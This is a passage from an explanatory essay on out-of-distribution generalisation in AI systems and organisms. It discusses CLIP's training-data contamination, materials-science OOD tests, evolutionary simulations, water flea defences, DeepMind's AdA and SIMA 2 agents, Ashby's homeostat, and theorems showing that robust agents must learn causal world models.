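Designers therefore have to choose an assumption about what stays the same. Arjovsky explains that an assumption that is too strong will not hold in real problems, while one that is too weak will not improve anything. A method in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) assumes that the reward and the effects of actions change roughly linearly near a trained context, so it can use experience from a single context to generate approximate experience of neighbouring ones. This kind of assumption is reasonable for a slightly worn wheel but poor for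 one that suddenly jams.

### Tests that were less new than they looked

In these examples we know exactly what the training data contained. For large AI models, establishing that can be harder than running the test.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match images with captions from a huge collection of web pages. Earlier image classifiers had trained mostly on photographs from the ImageNet dataset, and they did poorly on sketches, paintings and other renditions of the same objects. CLIP did much better on tests designed to expose this weakness. One suspected reason was that its training data contained copies of the test images. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), researchers removed training images that resembled the test images more closely than anything in ImageNet did. The retrained models lost little performance,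 so near-copies could not explain CLIP's success.

But removing near-copies of the test sketches leaves other sketches in place. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) reports at least 11 million renditions in the training set that the earlier study had pruned. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues distinguish *sample contamination*, where particular test items appear in the training data, from *domain contamination*, where other items of the same kind appear. To measure the effect of domain contamination, they labelled 19,000 web images by hand, trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions, and built a training set of about 57 million photographs. They also removed misplaced images from the tests.

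A CLIP model trained only on photographs correctly classified 17.8 per cent of the renditions, compared with 39.6 per cent for a model trained on an equally large random sample of web images. The photograph-only model did slightly better on photographs, so generally worse training does not explain the gap. When the researchers replaced 13 million of the photographs with renditions, accuracy on renditions rose to 40.8 per cent. The gap between the two kinds of model stayed about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images.

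These results suggest that more than half of CLIP's apparent OOD success on renditions came from training on renditions. The rest still counts as OOD success, because 17.8 per cent accuracy is far above chance on tests with hundreds of categories, and models that started with more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that CLIP generalises across styles, but much less than researchers had assumed.

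In materials science, the training sets are well documented and the difficulty is deciding what counts as new. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) reports over 700 tests in which models predicted the properties of a group of materials, such as every compound containing magnesium, after the whole group had been removed from the training data. Most of the tests were easy. When predicting formation energy (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements), one neural network achieved an R² above 0.95, where 1 is perfect, in 85 per cent of the tests that left out a single element. A much simpler model based on decision trees did so in 68 per cent.

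Li and colleagues explain this by separating two senses of OOD. A test is *statistically* OOD if some attribute, such as the presence of magnesium, has a different distribution from the training data. It is *representationally* OOD if the test materials fall outside the region that the training materials occupy in the model's internal description. About three-quarters of the magnesium compounds fell inside that region. 92 per cent of materials with five or more elements did too, although other researchers had presented success on these as an emergent ability of large models. But 87 per cent of oxygen compounds fell outside, and the R² for those was close to zero.

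More training often made no difference on these harder tests, or made the results worse. When the researchers left hydrogen compounds out of the training set and enlarged it from 10,000 to a million structures, the error on those compounds grew fivefold, even though the model kept improving on familiar materials. A developer who looked only at the easier tests would have wrongly concluded that more data helps everywhere.

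The boundary between inside and outside is approximate. The researchers projected each model's description of the materials onto two dimensions and chose how densely the training data must surround a point for it to count as inside. The models still made large errors on some materials inside the boundary. The boundary also depends on the description. Most of these models describe an element by attributes such as its place in the periodic table, so they place an element missing from the training data near similar ones. A model that gives each element an arbitrary label has no such neighbours to learn from. Chemists supplied the attributes, which makes them part of the model's history in the broad sense that includes design. The AI researcher François Chollet similarly grades generalisation partly by whether a situation is new to a system's developers as well as to the system.

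A model trained on much of the internet raises both problems, because nobody can be sure that any common kind of picture or text is missing from its training data. Developers can search for copies of test questions, but that deals only with sample contamination. Even if a puzzle was written after training ended, the data may have included thousands of the same type. A model that solves a problem no person had solved may have used only techniques from its training data. That would still be generalisation, but by new combination rather than extrapolation. To show more than this, researchers would need to control what goes into training, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did, or at least show that the relevant kind of example was absent. Someone who just wants a model that recognises sketches can train it on sketches.

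### Evolution as a training process

An organism's training data includes its ancestors' evolutionary history, so nobody can list it all. A condition that a species never meets in the wild may still resemble one it evolved to handle, as may be true of the barium-exposed flatworms. The history is also selective, because a danger that killed every animal it struck would have left no inherited defence, however often it occurred.

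Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) argue in *How evolution learns to generalise* that evolution can prepare organisms for conditions none of their ancestors met, even though natural selection cannot favour a trait for its future benefits. They compare this to a learning program's success on new examples. Past environments correspond to the training set, future environments to the test set, and the gene interactions that guide an embryo's development to the connections in a neural network.

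The researchers tested the idea in a simulation. Each organism resembled a simple insect with four body parts, such as forewings and a tail, and each part could be present, absent or something useless in between. A network of gene interactions turned an embryo's starting pattern into an adult form. The researchers defined eight useful forms, all built from the same parts in different combinations. They selected for only three of these, switching from one to another at regular intervals. They then fixed the evolved gene interactions, fed in random starting patterns and recorded which adult forms developed.

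The results depended on how fast the environment changed. When it switched every two generations, development produced a single compromise form that matched none of the three targets. When it switched every four million generations, development produced only the first target. At intermediate rates, development produced all three targets and occasionally three more forms that selection had never favoured, but no rate led to the whole family.

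The simulated organisms at first became better prepared for both past and unseen environments. Later they kept improving on past environments but became less prepared for unseen ones. Machine learning researchers would recognise this as *overfitting*, in which a system learns the peculiarities of its training examples rather than what they have in common.

Engineers reduce overfitting by adding noise to the training data or by penalising complicated models, and Kouvaris and colleagues tried the biological equivalents. Randomly varying the targets helped a little, as did penalising strong gene interactions. Penalising the number of interactions worked far better, and development then produced all eight forms. With fewer interactions, the network could still store each part separately but could no longer memorise whole bodies. In a further test, organisms evolved with noise or either penalty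 reached new targets in fewer generations.

The new forms were new combinations of familiar parts. The simulation produced no part that selection had never favoured, so the result does not extend to extrapolation. In *Facilitated Variation*, Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008) had similarly reported that populations of simulated logic circuits and RNA molecules that evolved under changing goals adapted quickly to new goals made from the same subgoals. As with the bound for classifiers, success depended on something staying the same, which in these simulations was the set of building blocks.

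*Evolutionary Connectionism* presents the link between learning and evolution as "much more than a superficial analogy", because simple systems of both kinds follow the same principles. Earlier work had shown a mathematical equivalence between the model of gene interactions that Kouvaris and colleagues used and learning in neural networks, but real development may not be close enough to the model for the equivalence to hold. The simulated world also suited the remedy, a penalty on interactions, because each body part was useful independently of the others. If forewings were useful only with a particular tail, the penalty could remove a connection that the organism needed.

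The researchers also chose the noise strengths and penalties that gave the best results on the unseen forms. A penalty on the number of interactions worked across a fairly wide range, but above that range development learned nothing. In nature, nobody tests evolution on future environments and adjusts the penalty, so real organisms would have this advantage only if the natural penalty on gene interactions happened to fall in the right range.

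The simulation also models adaptation in lineages rather than in individuals. Its organisms reached new targets through mutation and selection over as many as 2,500 generations. An animal that loses a limb has to cope within its own lifetime, using its inherited traits and past experience.

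## Flexibility and generalisation are different things

An animal that loses a limb may cope by switching to an old reserve, as the headless frog perhaps did, and then it is flexible without having gone beyond its history. An animal can also succeed under new conditions by doing what it always does. So the number of means and the newness of the conditions can vary independently:

| | Familiar conditions | New conditions |
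|---|---|---|
| **One means** | A thermostat turns on the heater after someone opens a window | A hedgehog rolls into a ball when an escaped zoo animal attacks it |
| **Several means** | A water flea grows spikes if there are predators in its pond, and saves the effort if there are none | A delivery robot works out how to steer against a jammed wheel, a fault that nobody planned for |

The hedgehog follows a rigid rule and curls up when threatened. This works on the zoo animal if spines deter that animal too. On a road, the hedgehog curls up in front of a car and dies. Its success against the zoo animal still counts as OOD generalisation, even though the rule is rigid. But we can't infer much from one such success about whether the rule will work in another new condition, unless we know what the first new condition had in common with the old ones.

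### New to whom?

AI researchers don't always use the word "flexibility" for having several means. François Chollet, in a 2019 paper on how to measure intelligence, uses it for a level of generalisation. At the bottom of Chollet's scale are programs that face nothing uncertain, such as one that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible continuation. Above them are three levels:

- *Robustness*, or local generalisation, is coping with "known unknowns", meaning new cases of a familiar task. An image classifier has it if it can label daylight photographs that were not in its training set.
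- *Broad generalisation*, which Chollet also calls "flexibility", is coping with situations that the developers could not have foreseen, across a wide category of related tasks. A household robot would have it if it could make coffee in any stranger's kitchen.
- *Extreme generalisation* is coping with entirely new tasks that have only abstract similarities to earlier ones. Chollet's main example is human beings.

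Chollet's "flexibility" therefore belongs in the right-hand column of the table, whereas flexibility in the sense of having several ways to reach a goal belongs in the bottom row. The coffee robot would be flexible in Chollet's sense even if it had only one way of making coffee. The water flea would not, although it can develop either of two body plans.

Chollet also distinguishes situations that are new only to the system from those that are also new to its developers. If an engineer has written a routine for a jammed wheel, the robot's first jam is new to the robot but not to the engineer. Handling that jam shows what Chollet calls *system-centric* generalisation, but not *developer-aware* generalisation. Without this distinction, developers could make a system look as general as they liked by adding knowledge or training data.

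One difficulty is that developers know many things that never affect their designs. If an engineer has seen a hundred jammed wheels without designing the robot to handle them, that experience doesn't help the robot. It is better to ask whether a condition influenced the system in any way than whether someone had encountered it.

The same question applies to evolution, which has no knowledge or foresight. A condition is part of an animal's history if natural selection under that condition shaped what the animal inherited, even if the animal itself has never encountered it.

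### Prepared switches

Many water fleas (*Daphnia*), which are tiny freshwater crustaceans, grow defences only when predators are around. *Sensory Ecology of Predator-Induced Phenotypic Plasticity* (Weiss, 2019) describes several of these defences. *Daphnia pulex* grows small spikes called neckteeth against phantom midge larvae, which seize young water fleas with their head appendages. *Daphnia longicephala* grows a crest against backswimmers, and *Daphnia lumholtzi* grows long head and tail spines against fish. Some species spend the day in deep water, where fish that hunt by sight are less likely to find them.

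Water fleas detect predators by chemical cues. The cues from midge larvae are fatty acids joined to the amino acid glutamine, which the larvae release when they digest a meal. Hahn, Effertz and colleagues (2019) found in *5α-cyprinol sulfate, a bile salt from fish, induces diel vertical migration* that a bile salt released by fish makes water fleas move to deeper water by day. Fish need the salt to digest fat, which explains why they have not evolved to stop releasing it.

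Rozenberg, Weiss and colleagues (2026) show in *Ontogenetic Sequence of Differential Gene Expression in Predator‐Induced Daphnia pulex* that the response depends little on an actual predator. They bred a single clone of *Daphnia pulex* for at least seven generations in water without predator cues. They then put 72 females carrying embryos into separate vials containing plain water, water in which midge larvae had been feeding, or water with a synthetic version of the larvae's cue. The young grew neckteeth in both kinds of treated water but not in plain water. The synthetic and natural cues also had similar effects on gene activity at each stage of development.

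Neither the water fleas in the experiment nor their recent ancestors had met a midge larva, so the cue was new to each animal, though not to its lineage. According to *Uncovering Ultrastructural Defences in Daphnia magna*, a defence of this kind evolves only if predation is unpredictable and sometimes heavy, a reliable signal reveals it, the defence works, and the defence does more harm than good when the predator is absent. All four conditions concern what happened to earlier generations. The water flea can switch on a defence that had already evolved, which makes it flexible under conditions familiar to its lineage.

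A switch like this is only as reliable as its cue. Researchers can trigger it in a laboratory with no predator present, while a new predator that released no familiar chemical would presumably not trigger it. Changes unrelated to predators can also interfere. *Allelochemical run-off from the invasive terrestrial plant Impatiens glandulifera decreases defensibility* reports that chemicals washing off Himalayan balsam weaken the defences of water fleas.

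The speed of a response is a poor guide to whether it was prepared in advance. Schilling, Ritter and Ohl (2019), in *From Crystallized Adaptivity to Fluid Adaptivity in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, contrast the slow "crystallized" adaptivity of training and evolution with the fast "fluid" adaptivity that these produce. They note that an insect walking round a curve changes the timing of its legs from step to step, so a controller that picks one gait from a stored set would struggle to keep up. Fluid adaptivity is therefore more than switching between stored responses. But curves are familiar to insects, so even a very fluid response can occur in familiar conditions.

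### New molecules, familiar problem

The vertebrate immune system is a harder case, because it did not evolve a separate response to each threat. As B cells and T cells (two kinds of white blood cell) develop, each one cuts and rejoins segments of its receptor genes, with random changes at the joins. This produces an enormous variety of receptors, most of which will never bind to anything dangerous. The body removes or disables many of the cells whose receptors bind strongly to its own tissues. When a virus arrives, the few cells whose receptors happen to fit it multiply. B cells also mutate their receptor genes as they multiply, and those that bind better tend to outnumber the rest, so the antibodies improve over the following weeks.

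In the early twentieth century, the immunologist Karl Landsteiner injected rabbits with proteins to which he had attached synthetic chemicals. The rabbits made antibodies that recognised those particular chemicals, which neither they nor their ancestors could have encountered in the wild.

The class of problem was not new to rabbits. Their ancestors had always had to deal with unfamiliar molecules that a protein receptor could bind, and had evolved a method of searching for a receptor that fits. The method does not work outside that class. Carbon monoxide is foreign and deadly, but the body makes no antibodies against it. Most small molecules provoke none either, unless they are attached to a larger carrier, as they were in Landsteiner's experiments.

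### Randomised simulations

Engineers can also prepare a robot for a class of conditions. They often train controllers in simulation, which is cheaper and safer than training real machines, but no simulation matches the real world exactly. In *domain randomisation*, they vary simulated properties such as friction, weight and lighting between runs. They hope the real world will fall within the range of conditions the controller was trained on.

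Suppose the delivery robot trains with the grip of each wheel set at random between 0.3 and 1. It then only has to interpolate to handle a real floor with a grip of 0.62. This is robustness to known unknowns, because the engineers knew that grip would vary but not by how much. But no grip setting in that range describes a robot that has lost a wheel.

The controller may drive in one cautious way across the whole range of conditions, or it may estimate the current conditions from the robot's recent movements and adjust. Rapid Motor Adaptation, a method of the second kind, trains the controller in two phases. First, a network receives the true values of the hidden factors from the simulator and learns to summarise them for the controller. A second network then learns to estimate that summary from recent movements alone, because a real robot has no access to the true values. *Out-of-Distribution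 Generalization with a SPARC* (2025) combines the two phases into one and tests a single driving policy on 100 vehicles that were not used in training. It performed as well as existing methods or better on conditions outside the training range, though the task was still driving.

### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

Randomisation usually varies the conditions of one task. The Adaptive Agents Team at DeepMind (2023) varied the tasks as well in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. Their Adaptive Agent, or AdA, can move about and carry objects in a simulated 3D world. Each task has its own layout, goal and rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, if a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both may vanish and a purple cube may appear. Some of these rules are hidden, so the agent must discover them by trial and error. There are more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks, and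 the team drew a training pool of 25 billion, made from 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games.

AdA got between one and six attempts at each training task, and each attempt lasted 10 to 40 seconds. The world reset after every attempt, but the agent kept its memory, so training rewarded it for using early attempts to find out the rules and later ones to exploit them. After training, the team froze the agent's neural network so that only the contents of its memory could change. During a test, AdA can therefore learn only by a procedure it acquired in training.

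The team tested AdA on two sets of single-player tasks. One contained 1,000 tasks from the training distribution, none of which had appeared in training. AdA improved with further attempts on more than 80 per cent of these. This shows that it can learn quickly within a familiar distribution, which is a considerable achievement but not OOD generalisation.

The other set contained 30 hand-written tasks designed to require many kinds of adaptation, which human players also attempted. AdA's median score rose with extra attempts about as steeply as theirs, or more steeply. In one task, AdA tried combinations of objects, ran into dead ends, found a pair that worked, and then fetched that pair more efficiently on later attempts. The comparison is better evidence of how quickly AdA adapts than of its overall skill, because the human players complained of lag in the game.

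These hand-written tasks were new, but they used the same kinds of object, goal and rule as the training pool. AdA did badly on tasks that had less in common with its training. In one task, the player has to use one object as a tool to move another, which was extremely rare in training. People could solve it, but AdA could not. AdA's ability to learn was also limited. The version trained on up to six attempts stopped improving after about 13, while a version with a longer memory, trained on up to 24, kept improving for more than half an hour.

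Later agents have faced larger changes. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent that Google DeepMind built from its Gemini language model and trained to play commercial video games with a keyboard and mouse. The team distinguishes new starting positions in a familiar game from entirely new games, which have their own graphics, menus and rules. In Minecraft, which was not among its training games, SIMA 2 completed at least some attempts at 26 of 50 kinds of task, compared with two for its predecessor.

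SIMA 2 had not played Minecraft before, but Gemini had learned from the internet, which is full of material about the game. That knowledge was not enough by itself, since two Gemini models without gameplay training succeeded at only 3.2 and 7.0 per cent of tasks even in SIMA 2's training games. The team also tested SIMA 2 on ASKA, a Viking survival game available only since June 2024, and it again did clearly better than its predecessor. Experienced gamers who had never played these titles succeeded at about 19 per cent of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32 per cent of the ASKA tasks on their first attempt. The team thinks SIMA 2 is approaching that level but advises against a direct comparison, because people tended to run out of time while the agent tended to explore badly.

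Although SIMA 2 had trained only in games and research simulations, it could also find its way to landmarks in photorealistic scenes made by Genie 3, a model that generates interactive worlds. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduces a successor to Genie 3 that adds sound and more advanced physics, so future tests of this kind could vary these as well as the scenery.

Other researchers have tried to bring AdA's way of learning, from memory and without retraining, to robots and other control problems. *Vintix II* (2026) notes that an earlier model of this kind adapted well on its training tasks but poorly on unseen ones, and reports a substantial improvement on unseen tasks. In *VLRLA* (2026), adding adaptation from memory to a robot model raised its success rate on unseen simulated tasks from 53.3 to 60.6 per cent. A reinforcement learning method that does not adapt from memory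 achieved a similar gain, reaching 60.8 per cent, though it uses data less efficiently.

### Does anything generalise out of distribution?

A sceptic could accept all these results and still argue that none of them is really OOD:

1. Something in the system's history made each success possible.
2. Whatever a system's history makes possible is in-distribution at some level of description.
3. Therefore nothing generalises out of distribution.

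The premise that history made each success possible is hard to deny. Even the hedgehog's lucky escape from the zoo animal depended on evolved spines. The second premise is also true if the description can be as abstract as the sceptic likes. Landsteiner's new molecules were still "things a receptor can bind", and Minecraft, though new to SIMA 2, was still "a game with a keyboard and mouse". If no narrower description fits, any condition can be described as "a physical situation".

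The conclusion leaves out the words "at some level". The premises show only that every success is in-distribution at some level of description, which nobody needs to deny. A door on the right is outside the range of door positions in the delivery robot's training, even though it is within the range of openings in walls.

The argument also does not distinguish the causes of a success from the conditions in which it happens. A system can use abilities from its history to handle a condition that its history never included. If Fields and Levin are right about the flatworms in barium, the worms applied an old remedy for overexcited nerve cells to a poison their ancestors had never encountered.

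The sceptic's reasoning cannot explain why AdA succeeded at some tasks and failed at others. The tool task that AdA failed was also in-distribution at some level, since it took place in the same simulated world with the same kinds of object. "Tasks that require using one object to move another" is a more useful description than "in-distribution", because such tasks were rare in training and AdA could not do them.

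The sceptic is still right that "OOD" means little until someone names the level at which the condition is new. Any condition is new if described in enough detail, down to where the dust lies in a corridor, and familiar if described broadly enough, so enthusiasts and sceptics can each choose a level that suits their case. Researchers can avoid this by naming the level before the test and checking the system's history at that level. Such a check could support or refute the claim that AdA can learn new tasks made from familiar kinds of rule, whereas "AdA generalises out of distribution" is too vague to check.

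## How a new means is found, and what the system must know

A delivery robot with no stored routine for a jammed wheel may still find a way to reach its charger. It can correct its course each time it drifts, try different motor settings until one works, or predict what its commands will now do and plan accordingly. These methods differ in how much the robot must know beforehand and in which changes make them fail.

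### Correcting errors as they appear

*Negative feedback* means measuring the gap between the present state and the goal, then acting to narrow it. The robot measures the angle between its heading and the direction of the charger, turns to reduce that angle, and measures again. Its engineers don't need to list everything that might push it off course, because a sloping floor, a worn tyre and a bump from a trolley all produce the same kind of error, and the same correction works for all three.

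Suppose the robot always commands a turn of half the error. Then after each correction

new error = (1 − g/2) × old error + d

Here g is the fraction of the commanded turn that happens, and d is any extra drift in degrees. In training g was 1 and d was 0, so each correction halved the error. If a worn tyre reduces g to 0.4, each correction still removes a fifth of the error. If a dragging wheel adds two degrees of drift each time and g is still 1, the error settles at four degrees, and the robot reaches the charger along a slightly curved path. Control engineers can remove this remaining error by making the controller also respond to the running total of past errors.

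Without drift, this rule works for any g between 0 and 4, although the controller contains no description of tyres or wheels. It fails badly when g is below 0. If a mechanic swaps two motor cables, g becomes −1 and each correction multiplies the error by 1.5, so a robot that starts one degree off course is more than 57 degrees off after ten corrections.

Feedback also fails when a system must first move away from its goal to reach it. If the only open route to the charger starts back down the corridor, taking it at first increases the straight-line distance that the robot is trying to reduce. The robot therefore stays against the nearest wall, as James's filings stay against the card. Its engineers could have it reduce the distance along the shortest open route instead, so that each step of the detour would count as progress, but the robot would need an accurate map to calculate that distance.

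### Trying other settings

In the late 1940s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, that could recover from a reversed connection. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each magnet's position controlled a current that flowed to all the units, so every magnet affected the others and, through them, itself. The magnets either settled near the centre or swung to their extremes, depending on the strength and direction of these connections.

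A second, slower process changed the connections. If a magnet stayed outside set limits, a stepping switch in its unit moved to a new position, which gave the connections new values. Ashby had taken many of these values from a table of random numbers. The four switches had 25 positions each, giving 390,625 combinations. The switching continued until all the magnets stayed within their limits.

Ashby called this ability *ultrastability*. The magnets stood for an animal's vital variables, such as body temperature, which must stay within limits for the animal to survive. The homeostat recovered when Ashby reversed one of its connections and when he tied two magnets so that they had to move together. Its design included no description of either fault. It needed only a sign that something was wrong, a set of alternatives that included a workable one, and enough time. It kept no record of earlier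 solutions, so if an old fault returned, it had to search again.

The time needed depends heavily on whether the system can keep partial successes. Suppose the robot's recovery depends on ten switches, and a random reset puts each one in the right position with probability one half. If the robot resets all ten whenever any switch is wrong, the chance of success on each trial is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so it needs 1,024 trials on average. Never repeating a combination would only halve that number. If the robot can reset one switch until it is right, then leave it alone and move on to the next, each switch takes two trials on average and all ten take 20. Resetting all the wrong switches at once, while keeping the right ones, takes only about five trials.

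At ten seconds a trial, the joint search for ten switches takes nearly three hours, while the one-at-a-time search takes 200 seconds. For 20 switches, the joint search takes about 121 days and the one-at-a-time search takes under seven minutes. Ashby used a similar calculation to argue that a complex organism could not adapt as a single whole in any reasonable time, and that its parts must be able to adapt somewhat separately. Search efficiency (K) expresses savings of this kind on a logarithmic scale.

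The shortcut works only if the robot can tell when a single switch is right. If the wheels don't move until all ten are right, the robot gets no sign of partial success. Keeping an early success can also lock in a mistake if the right position of one switch depends on the others.

The flatworms that grow barium-tolerant heads face a much larger search. Fields and Levin point out that there are astronomically many possible combinations of gene activity, and that many would kill the cell. Flatworm cells also turn over too slowly for random variants to compete as they do in bacteria. Yet the new heads differ from ordinary ones in the activity of only a handful of genes. Given the number of possible combinations, something must presumably narrow the search. If the cells do treat barium's effects as a familiar problem, they may be responding to a summary of their condition, such as a change in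 voltage across the membrane.

### Planning with a corrected model

A robot can also do most of its searching without moving. To do this, it needs a *world model*, an internal representation that predicts the results of its actions. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), the term now covers a wide range of systems, including video generators and learned simulators, but the narrower sense given above is enough here.

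The robot uses the model to predict the results of several sequences of actions, then starts on the best one. If the results differ from the prediction, it corrects the model and plans again. Suppose its map shows a door on the left but its camera shows a wall there. The robot marks that route as blocked and calculates the next shortest one, even if that route first leads away from the charger.

The same procedure can deal with a jammed wheel. The model predicts that a forward command will move the robot ten centimetres straight ahead, but the robot moves six centimetres and turns five degrees to the left. After a few measurements like this, the robot can calculate which mixture of forward and right-turn commands will keep it roughly straight. It can also recover from swapped motor cables, as long as its model can represent a command turning it the wrong way. The robot may still compare a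 thousand combinations of commands, but it tests them in the model, where collisions do no damage.

A model is easier to correct if separate parts of it describe the map, the wheels and the battery, because a change usually affects only one of them. The direction of cause and effect also matters. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) compared models of two variables, one of which causes the other. When the change affected the cause, a model with the correct causal direction adapted much faster than one with the reverse.

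Often the robot won't know which part of the model to correct. If it pulls to the left, a wheel may have jammed or the floor may be wet. It can give each explanation a probability and update both as it drives. Suppose the two start out equally likely, and the robot pulls left on 90 per cent of forward commands if a wheel is jammed and on 30 per cent if the floor is wet. After one pull to the left, the probability of a jam is 75 per cent, and after two it is 90 per cent. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) generalises this approach. Its agent plans with a joint belief about its current state and which change has occurred.

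### How many responses are enough?

Whatever method a system uses, it needs enough different responses, and Ashby's *law of requisite variety* gives a minimum. Suppose a system may face D different disturbances and has R responses, and no response leads to the same outcome for two different disturbances. Then each outcome can result from at most R disturbances, one for each response, so there must be at least D/R different outcomes. If the robot faces 12 wheel faults and has four corrections, there are at least three different outcomes, so it can't arrive safely every time. To reach the same outcome for every fault, it needs at least 12 corrections.

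The condition about outcomes matters because one response often works for many disturbances. A vehicle that flattens every fence doesn't need a different response for each kind. A response can also be a sequence of actions. A thermostat has only two commands, on and off, but ten successive choices between them form 1,024 possible sequences. Feedback therefore gives a simple device much more variety than its individual commands provide.

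Besides having enough responses, a system has to choose the right one. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", with a theorem that seemed to explain what this choice requires. People often cite the theorem as proof that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it.

Conant and Ashby proved a much weaker claim, about regulators that make the outcome as predictable as possible. The simplest of these always responds in the same way to the same state of the system, and they counted this fixed rule as a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the rule may give the same response in every state. If turning left is always best, a robot that always turns left satisfies the theorem, though its behaviour does not distinguish between states of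 the building. Predictability is also a strange standard of success, since a robot that hits the wall every time has a perfectly predictable outcome.

### What robust choices reveal

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) describe an environment by a *causal model*, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. *Regret* is how far an agent's average result falls short of the best achievable one. They proved that if an agent keeps its regret low across a large enough set of shifts, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences its results. If its regret is zero, the reconstruction is exact.

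The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The agent makes a single decision, which does not change the parts of the environment that affect its result. A medical diagnosis fits this description, but driving does not, because each move changes where the robot is next.
- No single policy is best in every version of the environment.
- The agent copes with all *local interventions* on the environment's variables and with all random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing its value or swapping yes for no.
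- The agent knows which shift has occurred.
- Whoever reconstructs the model knows which variables exist and how the agent's result depends on them.

The theorem assumes that someone tells the agent about the shift. This makes the theorem stronger, though it may seem unrealistic, because an agent that has to discover the shift faces a harder task and so needs at least as much knowledge. The theorem has exceptions only in finely balanced environments, such as one where a variable affects how widely the results vary but not their average.

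The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent switches from one choice to another. Suppose the delivery robot must choose a high-grip or a fast driving mode before entering a corridor, and scores one point if the mode suits the floor. The floor is slippery with probability 0.7 if a cleaner has been there and 0.1 otherwise. An investigator doesn't know these probabilities but can change the conditions, tell the robot about the change and see which mode it picks.

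1. The investigator sends in the cleaner, and the robot picks high grip.
2. The investigator then offers a mixture. With probability q the cleaner goes in, and otherwise someone dries the floor completely. The chance of a slippery floor is now 0.7q.
3. As the investigator lowers q, the robot keeps choosing high grip until q reaches 5/7, then switches to the fast mode.
4. At the switching point the two modes must be equally good, so the unknown probability multiplied by 5/7 equals one half. The investigator concludes that the probability is 0.7.

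Next, the investigator keeps the cleaner away and mixes this with a shift that wets the floor. The robot switches at q = 5/9, which means the floor is slippery with probability 0.1. The cleaner's visit raises this probability to 0.7, so the cleaner must affect the floor. These figures match a worked example in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025). An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, explains how the argument extends to a whole environment, where the agent must know how the direct causes of its result work, then the causes of those causes, and so on.

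An agent with some regret may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimates less accurate. When regret is small, the error in the reconstructed model grows in proportion to it, and the model may omit weak causal links.

Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that the full causal model is enough to calculate the best policy under any such shift, and for any other goal that depends on the same variables. An approximate model gives approximately optimal policies. So for this kind of decision, an approximate causal model is necessary and sufficient for low regret across the shifts.

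The theorem also limits what a system can learn from passive observation. Suppose the robot has only seen how often shiny floors are slippery. Polish may make floors slippery, or water may make them both slippery and shiny, and both explanations fit the data. If someone makes a dry floor shinier, the best driving mode changes only if the first explanation is true. Without further assumptions, no learning method can use those observations alone to guarantee low regret in both cases.

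In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan extend the 2024 theorem to agents whose actions change their environment, as the delivery robot's driving does. They also identify conditions under which the model of an environment shared by several agents can be reconstructed from one robust agent.

### New goals in the same environment

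Richens and colleagues asked what an agent must know to achieve many different goals in one unchanging environment. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, all observable, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

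Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. An investigator can estimate P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose a push opens a sticking door with probability P = 0.8. The investigator gives the robot a goal that it can meet in two ways: push the door 100 times with at most r successes, or push it 100 times with more than r. The robot's first move commits it to one of these. A capable robot chooses "more than r" when r is small and switches to "at most r" as r rises past about 80. The investigator can therefore estimate P from the value of r at which the robot switches. If δ is 0.1, the maximum error in this estimate is about 0.20 for goals with ten subgoals and 0.06 for goals with 100.

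The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.01, the maximum error with 100 subgoals is about 0.015, which is larger than P. So an agent could meet the standard and know almost nothing about an unlikely fault.

The theorem also does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, such as a feedback controller that only reduces its current error. Richens and colleagues proved that even optimal choices by such an agent need not reveal anything about these probabilities. That leaves some room for the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that the world is its own best model and that a robot can act intelligently by reacting to what it senses. But according to the theorem, an agent that reliably achieves long sequences of subgoals must learn about its environment.

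In a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. The models' average error fell as the agents became able to achieve longer goals.

However, this theorem alone doesn't cover a jammed wheel, because it assumes that the environment stays the same. Richens and colleagues argue that coping with new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than coping with new goals. An agent may know which state tends to follow each action without knowing which of two simultaneous features of that state causes the other. This gap in its knowledge matters only when someone changes one of the features.

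### Random choices, averages and memory

Several papers in 2026 relaxed the assumptions of the 2025 proof, which requires an agent that never chooses at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that an agent that sometimes chooses at random must still learn about its environment. If one side of a bet is clearly better, a capable agent must choose that side with probability above one half, and an investigator can detect this by repeating the question. The proof for random agents requires a failure rate, δ, below one half. Cifuentes also extends the theorem to environments that the agent can only partly observe.

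*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires an agent to have low regret, meaning it falls only slightly short of the best possible result, on average rather than on every goal. Suppose one side of a bet wins 80 per cent of the time. An agent that falls 3 per cent short of the best possible result can choose the wrong side only 4 per cent of the time. If the better side wins just 51 per cent of the time, an agent with the same shortfall can choose the wrong side about three-quarters of the time. Tests that are close to a coin toss are therefore weak evidence of what an agent knows.

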